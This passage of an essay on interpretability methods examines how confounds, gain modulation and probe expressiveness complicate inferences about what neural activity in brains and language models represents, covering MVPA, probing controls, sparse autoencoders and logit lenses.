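Gessell, Geib and De Brigard add four objections in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*. One is that the same classifier can support different labels. Suppose a neuroscientist decodes "living" and "non-living" from brain responses to a set of pictures in which, by chance, all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. A colleague who finds the data without the labels could sort the pictures by size and train an equally accurate classifier on the same brain patterns. Neither could tell from the data which of them had identified what the patterns represent.

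Haxby's group reported distinct patterns for bottles, chairs and other objects in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex. Konkle and Oliva later found that patterns in the same part of the brain depended on whether an object was larger or smaller than a person, and Konkle and Caramazza also found a division between animate and inanimate things. A pattern labelled "bottle" might therefore partly reflect the fact that bottles are smaller than people.

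An experimenter can separate size from life by adding large animals and small objects. Gessell and colleagues accept that this is the best response in practice but insist that some other overlapping category could always remain. This objection to the dictum seems too demanding, because the dictum is a claim about strong evidence rather than proof. Almost any scientific claim has alternatives that nobody has thought of. The objection is much stronger when researchers can name a likely alternative and have not controlled for it.

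Their objection about misrepresentation is harder to answer with a better choice of pictures. Suppose the classifier labels a cow "non-living". If the brain pattern represents whether something is alive, this looks like a mistake, but if the pattern represents size, it correctly represents the cow as large. The classifier can also mislabel an animal that the volunteer recognised. A reviewer suggested studying trials on which volunteers make mistakes, but Gessell and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because people also make mistakes when they are tired or press the wrong button.

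The other two objections apply even to a researcher who only wants to know what a pattern correlates with. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs ignores everything the two have in common. If it relies on friendliness, it might confidently label a friendly-looking teddy bear "dog" but score a rabbit near the midpoint, even though the rabbit is much more like both animals than the teddy bear is. In a memory experiment, a score near the midpoint could mean that the volunteer recalled both items or neither. Adding a third, neutral category helps to separate these cases, but the researcher still doesn't know which properties the classifier uses to recognise the neutral category.

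Finally, a failure to decode might be due to the pictures, the type of classifier or the resolution of the scanner. Gessell and colleagues estimate that a voxel three millimetres wide contains about 630,000 neurons, so the signals from two groups of neurons with different preferences can easily cancel out within it. They conclude that evidence for neural representation will probably require interventions, such as stimulating cells. Interpreting the results of those interventions would also require a theory. For example, according to predictive coding, a V1 neuron that seems to code for orientation might instead signal the mismatch between what the brain expected and what the eyes received.

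### When a classifier reads difficulty instead of a rule

The overlapping property can also be how hard someone finds the task. *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) uses the example of a task rule, which is a flexible mapping from stimuli to responses. Several earlier studies had used activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control, to decode which rule people were following. Todd and colleagues showed that differences in response time can produce such a result, even when the two rules are equally difficult on average.

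The blogger Neuroskeptic (2013), in *fMRI*, illustrates the problem with an example in which people imagine apples in one task and bananas in another. Some people might find apples easier, perhaps because they ate one for breakfast, while others find bananas easier. Any brain region that works harder on difficult tasks would then show different activity for the two fruits within each person, without representing either fruit.

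The error comes from how researchers combine participants. In a made-up example, two people follow rules A and B, and a brain region's average activity equals the response time in milliseconds divided by 100. Activity on single trials varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Response time, A | Response time, B | Activity, A minus B | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
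| Person 1 | 700 | 600 | +1 | 84% |
| Person 2 | 600 | 700 | −1 | 84% |
| Average | 650 | 650 | 0 | 84% |

Activity is higher under rule A in person 1 and under rule B in person 2. A conventional analysis averages these opposite differences, so they cancel, and it correctly finds no effect of the rule. Multivariate pattern analysis usually trains a separate classifier for each person and averages the accuracies. Person 1's classifier learns that high activity means rule A, while person 2's learns that it means rule B. Accuracy doesn't depend on the direction of the difference, so the opposite effects don't cancel, and the average accuracy is 84 percent.

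Experimenters often balance a design across participants, for example by giving half of them rule A first, so that practice or fatigue affects the two rules equally on average. This protects the conventional analysis, but each person's classifier can still use the order of the rules.

The correction uses linear regression. For each person, the researcher estimates how much activity increases with response time across trials, subtracts that part from every trial, and trains the classifier on what is left. In the example, the remaining activity has the same average under both rules, and accuracy drops to 50 percent.

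In an fMRI experiment by Todd and colleagues, the standard pattern analysis appeared to reveal representations in prefrontal cortex of the rules people were following, while the conventional analysis found nothing. The pattern result disappeared once they controlled for each person's response times. Activity in such a region still predicts which rule a person is following, and Todd and colleagues object only to saying that the region represents the rule.

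It is unclear how common this problem is. In *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) tried two ways of removing response time from their own data on task rules, and both had a negligible effect on decoding. Todd's result therefore shows that response time can produce apparent rule decoding, but not that it explains the earlier findings. Woolgar and colleagues still recommend multivoxel pattern analysis, but accept that its greater sensitivity makes it less specific.

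*BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* cites a survey of 170 fMRI studies of all kinds, which found that only 9 percent had explicitly modelled response time. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* describes a more careful procedure, in which the researchers repeated their decoding with response times included in the model to see whether accuracy fell. They also tried to decode from the primary auditory cortex, where accuracy should have been at chance because the region had no part in the task.

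### What a correction can remove

Correcting for confounds can itself bias decoding results. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested two corrections by decoding gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size, which is larger in men on average. Choosing a subset of men and women with similar brain sizes made accuracy too high, because it tended to discard the people who were hardest to classify. Regressing out brain size from the whole dataset made accuracy too low, in some cases significantly below chance, so this method can hide a real effect. The second bias disappeared when they repeated the regression within each split of the data into training and test sets.

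Even when done correctly, regressing out response time also removes any signal about the rule that varies with it. If one rule takes longer to apply, a region that represents the rule will carry some of this signal, and removing it could make the region appear to represent less than it does. The correction can also remove too little, because response time is only a proxy for difficulty. People can try harder and answer just as fast, and a classifier could still use that extra effort after the correction.

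The brain may also represent difficulty. *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition* reports that patterns of brain activity tracked both the reward and the difficulty of a task, even after controlling for response time. A system that decides whether a task is worth the effort could use a difficulty signal. Snoek and colleagues point out that the same variable can be a signal to one researcher and a confound to another. Regression can separate rule from difficulty when the two vary independently, but it can't show which of them a region represents.

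### Gain in single neurons

Difficulty is hard to pin down because experimenters can't observe it directly. Physiologists have clearer cases of modulation, in which they record a neuron's responses to the same stimuli while the animal is in different states. They plot the responses as a tuning curve, which shows, for example, how strongly the neuron fires for each orientation of a line. A pure gain multiplies the whole curve:

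response = g(state) × f(orientation)

The curve gets taller or shorter, but its peak stays at the same orientation and its width does not change.

Attention acts in roughly this way. McAdams and Maunsell (1999) measured how 262 neurons in macaque area V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing, and 135 neurons in V1 responded to 12 orientations in each of two attention states. The two monkeys attended either to a stimulus in the part of the visual field that the neuron responds to or to one elsewhere. Attention to the neuron's part of the visual field increased responses by a median of 26 percent in V4 and 8 percent in V1, without systematically changing the width of the tuning curves.

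Running has a larger effect in mice. Niell and Stryker (2010) held the animals' heads still and let them run on a freely turning ball. When the mice started running, the visual responses of most V1 neurons more than doubled, but their selectivity and spontaneous firing did not change. Responses in the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eye to V1 did not increase, so the increase in V1 did not originate in the eye.

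Attention could make a stimulus easier to decode by increasing the differences between the brain's responses to different orientations. In an fMRI study that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, Jehee and colleagues showed people two gratings and asked them to attend to one. They could decode the orientation of the attended grating more accurately from activity in visual cortex. A rise in accuracy can therefore mean that the brain is processing the same content more strongly. But accuracy can also rise when activity falls, as Kok and colleagues found in V1 for gratings with an expected orientation.

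One could also train a classifier to read from V1 whether an animal is running or standing. It might well succeed, since the responses differ so much in size. On Niell and Stryker's evidence alone, running would be a modulating feature. But Saleem and colleagues (2013) recorded from V1 while mice ran through a virtual environment, and found that nearly half of the neurons responded to a weighted sum of running speed and the speed of the visual scene. An animal could use such a sum to estimate how fast it is moving, in which case running speed would help fix the content of the activity.

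### Gain fields and the location of a target

The parietal cortex, which helps to guide movements, provides the best-known case of a gain that contributes to content. When the eyes move, the image of a stationary object moves across the retina. To locate the object relative to the head, the brain has to combine its position on the retina with the position of the eyes:

location relative to head = location on retina + eye position

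In 1985 Andersen, Essick and Siegel recorded from single parietal neurons while monkeys looked in different directions. Many neurons responded to stimuli at a particular location on the retina. Eye position changed how strongly they responded, but not which location they responded to. Their activity was roughly the product of two factors, one for location on the retina and one for eye position. Neuroscientists call this dependence on eye position a gain field.

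Each of these neurons, taken alone, seems to represent location on the retina, with eye position as a modulator. Zipser and Andersen (1988) showed that the population can also carry a target's location relative to the head. They trained a small neural network to compute this location from the target's location on the retina and the position of the eyes. After training, many units in the middle layer resembled the parietal neurons in that they responded to retinal location and eye position scaled their responses up or down. The network acquired these gain fields by learning the task rather than having them built in.

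A simpler example with two units shows how this can work. Let r be the target's location on the retina and e the position of the eyes, both measured in units of 20 degrees, with positive values to the right. The values of r and e run from −1 to 1, and the units respond as follows:

n₁ = (1 + r)(1 + e)

n₂ = (1 − r)(1 − e)

Whenever they respond at all, unit 1 responds most to targets at the far right of the retina and unit 2 to targets at the far left. Eye position only scales their responses. But multiplying out the brackets and subtracting gives

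(n₁ − n₂) / 2 = r + e

which is the target's location relative to the head.

| Eye position | Location on retina | n₁ | n₂ | (n₁ − n₂) / 2 | Location relative to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 10° left | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 10° left |
| 10° right | 10° left | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | Straight ahead |
| 20° right | 10° left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 10° right |

The image falls on the same part of the retina in all three rows. If a downstream reader computes this difference, changing only the eye position shifts its estimate of the target's location from the left of the head to the right. Eye position is therefore a content-fixing feature of the pair, although it only scales the response of each unit.

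This works because the two units have different gains. As the eyes turn right, unit 1 responds more strongly and unit 2 more weakly, so the balance between them changes. If both had the gain 1 + e, half the difference between them would be r(1 + e). Eye position could then make the answer stronger or weaker, but not turn "left" into "right". The cat-and-dog network had a shared gain of this kind, which changed only the length of the activation, while gains that differ between units also change its orientation.

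Other downstream cells could extract different quantities from the same kind of population. If two more units respond as (1 + r)(1 − e) and (1 − r)(1 + e), one weighted sum of the four gives r alone and another gives e alone. A linear classifier could recover r, e and their sum perfectly. Zipser and Andersen knew which quantity their network used because they had trained its output layer to report location relative to the head. Decoding that location from a monkey's parietal cortex would show that the information is available there. To show that the monkey's brain uses it, researchers would still have to find the cells that receive and use it, or change the activity and see whether the monkey looks or reaches to a different place.

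## Evidence from probes trained on labelled examples

Interpretability researchers have cleaner data than neuroscientists and can run a language model on as many sentences as they like. But with so much data, a probe can learn to do the task itself, and its score is then better evidence of what the probe learned than of what the model represents. Researchers have developed several controls for this and other causes of misleadingly high scores.

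### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for parts of speech can often succeed by recognising words. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that identifies "dog" from the activation and has memorised its label will score well, even if the network doesn't represent which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to measure how well a probe can memorise labels in this way. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 parts of speech and used the same label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. No network could have learned these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

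Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with a wide hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with a narrow hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

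The linear probe and the wide MLP are about equally accurate on the real task, at 97.2 and 97.3 percent, but the linear probe gets 71.2 percent of the made-up labels right and the MLP gets 92.8 percent. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's two accuracies, is therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. The MLP's high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that good at memorising words could have reached a similar score without using anything ELMo had learned.

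Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to decode from that layer. They also ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and the linear probe still reached 96.3 percent accuracy.

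The control task has limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best possible model for the control task only memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a learned prompt that makes the language model itself name the part of speech. This method scored 74.48 percent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. This accounts for how hard the labels are to learn as well as how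 many the probe gets right.

Researchers can adapt random labels to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they were using information beyond position.

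Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That is fair if "encodes" only means that a probe can read the property without much memorising. But selectivity can't distinguish content-fixing from modulating features. The control score depends on the activations, the type of probe and how often each label occurs, but not on what the real labels mean. In the cat-and-dog network, the animal and the gain each have two equally frequent labels, and linear probes read both without error, so they have the same expected control score and the same selectivity.

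### Why a more expressive probe proves less

Hewitt and Liang point out that if an activation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The probe's success then shows only that the input contained the information needed for the task.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe an extreme case in which engineers train a language model to write image captions from the activations of a vision network they leave unchanged. The language model is in effect a very expressive probe. But its fluent captions don't show that the vision network represents English sentences, because nobody trained that network to produce text.

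The same thing can happen in the cat-and-dog network. Suppose a researcher wants to detect pictures that show either a faint cat (gain 1) or a vivid dog (gain 2). No linear probe can separate these two cases from the other two. But a probe that can multiply succeeds by computing

(h₁ − h₂) × (h₁ + h₂ − 6)

which is −4 for the faint cat and −8 for the vivid dog, but 8 for the vivid cat and 4 for the faint dog. Neither reader in the network responds to this property. The probe has put it together from the animal and the gain, which were both present.

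Hewitt and Liang suspected that something similar happened with their MLP probe. It often mislabelled "Systems" in names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, perhaps because it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

There is also a case for expressive probes. Davies and Khakzar note that neural networks are highly non-linear, and that only the final layer has to arrange its activations so that a linear rule can separate the answers. A linear probe could miss a property that an earlier layer encodes non-linearly. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, MLPs were the most accurate at predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on, even after tuning for selectivity. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence when the probe is simple, but a negative result is weaker evidence.

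Hewitt (2024), in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, describes what probes measure as "usable information", the information that a given family of probes can extract. He also develops conditional probing, which measures how much of this information an activation adds to a baseline, such as the word's identity. If the probe does no better with the activation than with the word alone, the activation adds nothing that this kind of probe can use. The result depends on the baseline, and for years researchers rarely compared their most striking results with a strong baseline.

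### Static word embeddings as a baseline

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tests a baseline that uses static word embeddings and involves no processing by a network. A static word embedding is a fixed list of numbers for a word that reflects which other words it tends to appear with, so "sharp" has the same numbers in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each name, sentence or story by the average of its words' embeddings, which discards word order, and repeated the analyses behind four published findings about language models.

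Gurnee and Tegmark used the activations of Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. In 25 models, Tagliabue and colleagues separated descriptions of pain from other sentences. Sofroniew and colleagues used the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify the emotions of characters in stories. The last two groups also make claims about how the directions they found affect the models' behaviour, but Barenholtz does not test those claims.

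For numerical properties the measure is R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Suppose three cities lie at latitudes 0, 30 and 60, so the mean is 30 and the squared distances from it add up to 1,800. Predictions of 10, 30 and 50 have squared errors that add up to 200, which gives an R² of 0.89. Predictions of 20, 30 and 40 give 0.56. Always predicting the mean gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative R².

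For yes-or-no properties the measure is AUC, another name for the AUROC in the sleeper-agent experiment, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Property | Measure | Static embeddings | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 (Llama-2) |
| Year of death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 (Llama-2) |
| Pain against other sentences | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 (25 models) |
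| Each of 12 emotions against the rest | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | No comparison on the same stories |

Word associations can carry information about geography because people write differently about different places. The names of places further east had embeddings closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western names were closer to American universities such as Purdue. Closeness to some of these words correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, even though none of the words refers to a coordinate.

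Llama-2 was still much better than the static embeddings on places and dates. Barenholtz found that most of its advantage came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Predicting the average coordinates of a place's country is enough to reach an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe, a static embedding. Within centuries, no representation put people in even roughly the right order.

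This is partly a consequence of the measure. If 96 percent of the variation in latitude lies between countries, any large gain in R² has to come from identifying the country more accurately. Knowing a town's country is also real geographical knowledge, but it isn't a map, and Gurnee and Tegmark had described their findings as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

An average of word embeddings also doesn't distinguish between places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each of which represents a single place or person. These reached an R² of 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Llama-2-7B reached about 0.90 and 0.82, and the smaller Pythia-2.8B reached 0.77 for latitude and 0.81 for longitude. The comparison favours the static vectors because each is already matched to the right place or person, and because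 both the vectors and the datasets draw on Wikipedia. Predictions with similar R² values can also differ in precision. Half of Pythia's predictions were within 1,192 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the article vectors.

Barenholtz also removed the part of Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from the word embeddings. This took out at most a third of the variation in the activations but reduced the probe's R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation along random directions made almost no difference. Much of the information the probe decoded from Llama-2 was therefore also present in the word embeddings.

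The pain study used sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Simple keyword counts reached an AUC of at most 0.73, which had seemed to rule out vocabulary as an explanation, but static embeddings closed about half the gap between that score and the language models' scores. The embeddings did much worse at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences (0.66–0.71), which the language models could do in every case. The static direction probably reflects intensity as well as pain. This intensity belongs to the experience in the sentence, not to how strongly a network processes it, so it is not gain.

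In the emotion study, the writer of the stories was told never to name the emotion, so that probes would have to find the concept rather than the word. Static embeddings passed this test too, because stories about grief share vocabulary even when none contains the word "grief". A direction computed from the emotion's name alone reached an AUC of 0.75–0.80. This case is weaker than the others because the original stories are not public and Barenholtz used 709 stories that another language model wrote from the same instructions.

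Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. The largest model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B. The baseline can't be used to evaluate experiments in which researchers change activations and observe the effect on behaviour, or to test cases where one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same.

Linear probes reach an AUC above 0.85 on an average of static embeddings, even though no later processing uses that average. The average therefore can't modulate processing, and on any account that requires use, it doesn't fix content either. So a probe can score this high where neither role exists. A similar score on a language model doesn't show that both roles are absent there, because the model starts from word embeddings and might well use the same associations to answer a question about where a city is.

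### When labels match the dataset

The way researchers collect their examples can also introduce a confound. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probed the language model Qwen3-14B for three types of reasoning: deduction, generalising from examples and finding the best explanation. They took 250 problems for each type, using a different benchmark for each. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy.

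But each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so the labels for type and benchmark were equivalent, and a probe for the benchmark also reached 100 percent. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject matter, and one offers two possible answers instead of four, so the probe could have told them apart without detecting reasoning. When Sahoo and colleagues regressed out the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, close to the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format.

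That conclusion is too strong, because this regression would have removed almost any difference between the types of reasoning. The same problem would arise in the cat-and-dog network if we used only pictures with gain 1 and all the cats came from one website and all the dogs from another. Regressing out the website would subtract (3, 1) from every cat and (1, 3) from every dog. Every picture would become (0, 0), and a probe could only guess, even though the original activations represented the animal. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed real signal, and they leave it to later work to regress out only the number of options and the response length.

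Their other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weak. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and it matched the expected type only 42.5 percent of the time. Steering the model between types did not work statistically significantly better than steering it in random directions, but this test used at most 15 problems and a single model. The safe conclusion is that a perfect probe score is not enough to distinguish reasoning from format when each type of reasoning comes from its own dataset. A better test would compare types of problem within one benchmark, with the same layout throughout.

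If a model processes multiple-choice questions differently from other questions, whatever their subject, then format is a modulating feature. A researcher who regresses it out as a confound would then remove one of the two kinds of feature the probe is meant to distinguish.

### Predicting activations from features

Barenholtz and Sahoo and colleagues each had to choose which alternative explanation to remove. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, handle several at once by reversing the direction of the probe. An ordinary probe predicts a feature from the activation. Their encoding probe predicts the whole activation from a set of known features, such as the speaker, the speech sound and the grammatical role of a word. The measure of error is the unexplained variance:

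UV = 1 − R²

To find out what one feature contributes, they train the probe again without it and see how much the error grows:

contribution of a feature = UV without it − UV with all features

A feature that only duplicates the others contributes nothing, because the remaining features can replace it. All contributions are also measured on one scale, as shares of the variation in the activations, whereas decoding scores for different features are hard to compare.

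A probe can decode a feature that contributes little to a model's activations. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer, but speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity to the activations as a whole. The mismatch between decoding and contribution was greater in a version that Shen and colleagues tuned to identify speakers. In its top layers, speaker identity accounted for nearly all the variation and speech sounds contributed almost nothing, although a probe could still decode them.

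The encoding probe also helped address an old concern that probes for syntax might only be detecting word identity. Removing the syntactic features increased the error even when the probe still had static word embeddings. The syntactic features and the embeddings therefore each contributed separately, in BERT as well as in the speech models.

At first sight, this method might help to separate the two roles. In a system that recognises speech, the speaker's voice mostly affects how the words are processed, whereas a system that identifies speakers has to represent whose voice it is. Speaker identity contributed less in the version tuned for speech recognition than in the base model, and much more in the version tuned for identifying speakers, as one would expect if a feature contributed more when it was part of what the representation is about.

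But a feature's contribution depends on how much it varies, and a modulating feature can vary a lot. Suppose an encoding probe for the cat-and-dog network predicts each activation by adding one amount for the animal and another for the gain. The table compares the original network with one in which the gain is either 1 or 4.

| Possible gains | UV with both features | Contribution of the animal | Contribution of the gain |
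|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

With the larger range, the gain contributes more than the animal. The reader still outputs "cat" for every cat and "dog" for every dog, so neither feature has changed its role.

Shen and colleagues used word embeddings with 100 numbers each and acoustic features with only 25. When they compressed the embeddings to 25 numbers, the contribution of the words fell to about 57 percent of its original size. They advise caution in ranking different features and put more trust in comparing one feature across models.

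The unexplained variance in the cat-and-dog network might be more useful than the ranking. It arises because the gain multiplies the response to the animal instead of adding to it, so a probe that also had a term for each combination of animal and gain could predict every activation exactly. Researchers could look for such terms as a sign that one feature scales the response to another, although Shen and colleagues did not test this. Finding them would not prove that a feature only modulates processing, because eye position also multiplies the responses of parietal neurons, yet it helps to determine where a target lies relative to the head.

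### A feature that passes every control

When a language model processes the word "sheep", it might represent whether the word is plural, which depends on the rest of the sentence. It might also represent its confidence about this, which might only affect how readily later layers use that information. Suppose linear probes can decode both properties with high selectivity, while static embeddings fail at both because "sheep" has the same embedding in every sentence. Suppose also that the researcher uses the same sentence format throughout, and an encoding probe finds that each property makes its own contribution. Both properties would then pass every control in this section, although plurality fixes content and confidence modulates processing.

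The static baseline may even bias the selection towards modulating features. It screens out content that words carry by themselves, such as the country a city's name suggests, but not confidence, priority or gain that arises during processing, since static embeddings involve no processing. Beating the baseline by a wide margin shows that the network did something with the input, but the network could have been working out the content or adjusting how to process it.

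A probe that passes these controls is therefore good evidence that a property is present, rather than that the probe's success comes from memorising, vocabulary or format. It isn't evidence that anything in the network uses the property, because networks can carry properties irrelevant to the task they learned. Davies and Khakzar regard this as perhaps the most important concern about probing. To find out how later parts of the network use a feature, researchers have to intervene. Amnesic probing, for example, removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's predictions change.

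## Evidence from methods that describe activations without labels

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has thought of and labelled. It can easily miss modulating features, because datasets often label topics or parts of speech but rarely label how confidently a network processes them. Other methods work without labels. Sparse autoencoders split activations into directions, lenses turn an activation into a ranked list of words, and verbalisers describe it in sentences. But someone still has to interpret the result, and a word such as "uncertain" could describe either the text or the network's processing of it.

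### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m·d_m

The dictionary contains the directions d₁ to d_m, often many thousands of them, and b is a constant. An encoder computes the strengths f₁ to f_m from h, and most of them are zero. In the basic version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_m|)

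The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous strengths. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

In the cat-and-dog network, this penalty hides the gain. One dictionary has a direction for cats, (3, 1), and one for dogs, (1, 3). Another has a direction for the gain, (1, 1), and two for the animal, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With all directions rescaled to length 1, both dictionaries can reconstruct every activation. But for a cat at gain 1, the strengths add up to 3.16 with the first dictionary and 4.24 with the second, so training favours the first. That dictionary has directions for "cat" and "dog" but none for the gain, which shows only in how strongly those two directions are active.

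A modulating feature is easier to find if it adds to the activation instead of multiplying it. For example, a network might add the same vector whenever its output is uncertain, whatever the topic. A sparse autoencoder could learn a direction for that vector, but the researcher would still have to label it.

### How directions get their names

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this training doesn't require the directions to be readable. A person or a language model labels each direction afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Bills and colleagues automated this labelling in 2023 for neurons in the language model GPT-2, and scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on text. They acknowledged that this score can't distinguish a label for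 what the neuron does from a label for something that merely correlates with it.

Suppose the network with the "unsure" direction is most often unsure about medieval kings. A label such as "medieval history" would predict the direction's activity quite well on similar text. But the direction doesn't represent any king, and the label doesn't describe its effect, which might be to make the network's later layers produce more hedged answers.

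Researchers can also name a direction after the words it makes more likely in the output. Such a name is closer to describing what the direction does, but a feature that only changes how later layers process something else may not favour any particular word.

### "Reasoning" features that track vocabulary

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests a common way of choosing and naming directions. Researchers compare text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that doesn't, and call the directions whose activations differ most "reasoning features". But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, since written reasoning often uses words such as "wait" and "therefore".

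The sparsity penalty could make this worse. If the dictionary's directions are at right angles to one another, a penalty of weight λ reduces the size of every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than that to zero. For example, if λ is 1 and the word "wait" contributes a strength of 3 along a single direction, the penalty reduces it to 2.5. If the rest of the reasoning adds a vector also of length 3 but spread evenly over 100 directions, its strength along each is only 0.3, so the penalty removes all of it. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised autoencoder.

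They then took the 100 directions that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each direction into text without reasoning. Between 45 and 90 percent of the directions became significantly more active, including some with only small effects. In the 14 combinations for the three main models, between 23 and 66 percent showed a large effect, a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

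For 248 directions that passed this test, a language model guessed what each responded to and wrote counterexamples, which were either passages that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the direction or paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. None of the directions met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

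This test is severe. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a direction that usually tracks reasoning could still fail. The result also covers only single directions, and Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many. But it shows that a large difference in activation between two sets of texts is not enough to justify calling a direction "reasoning".

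A direction that responds to "wait" might still affect reasoning, for example by making later layers recheck the previous step. It would then be a modulating feature with a misleading name. In a small steering experiment, adding one of three such directions to a model's activations reduced its accuracy on a set of science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 percent, while adding another reduced it only to 33.3 percent. But a large change in almost any direction can disrupt a network, so the larger drop does not show what that direction normally does.

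### The logit lens

At the end of a language model, a matrix W_U converts the final activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens.) The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result lists the words the model would predict if layer ℓ were its last. The lens works best in late layers. Earlier layers may encode the same thing along different directions, so the words the lens produces there often make little sense.

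Because of the rescaling, a logit lens on the cat-and-dog network would give the same list for a faint cat as for a vivid one. A gain on only part of the activation could change the probability of "cat", but so could better evidence that the animal is a cat. A feature that affects the route of processing would appear in the list only if the vocabulary had a word for it and the network encoded it along a direction that favours that word.

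### Representations a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues refined the logit lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's final layer, at the same position or a later one:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

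Averaging over many positions in 1,000 prompts is meant to capture the model's general readiness to output a word, rather than the word's role in one prompt. If J_ℓ leaves every activation unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues use a method that gives every word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. They define the "J-space" as the set of activations that combine a few of these directions, typically up to 25, none with a negative weight. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in activations.

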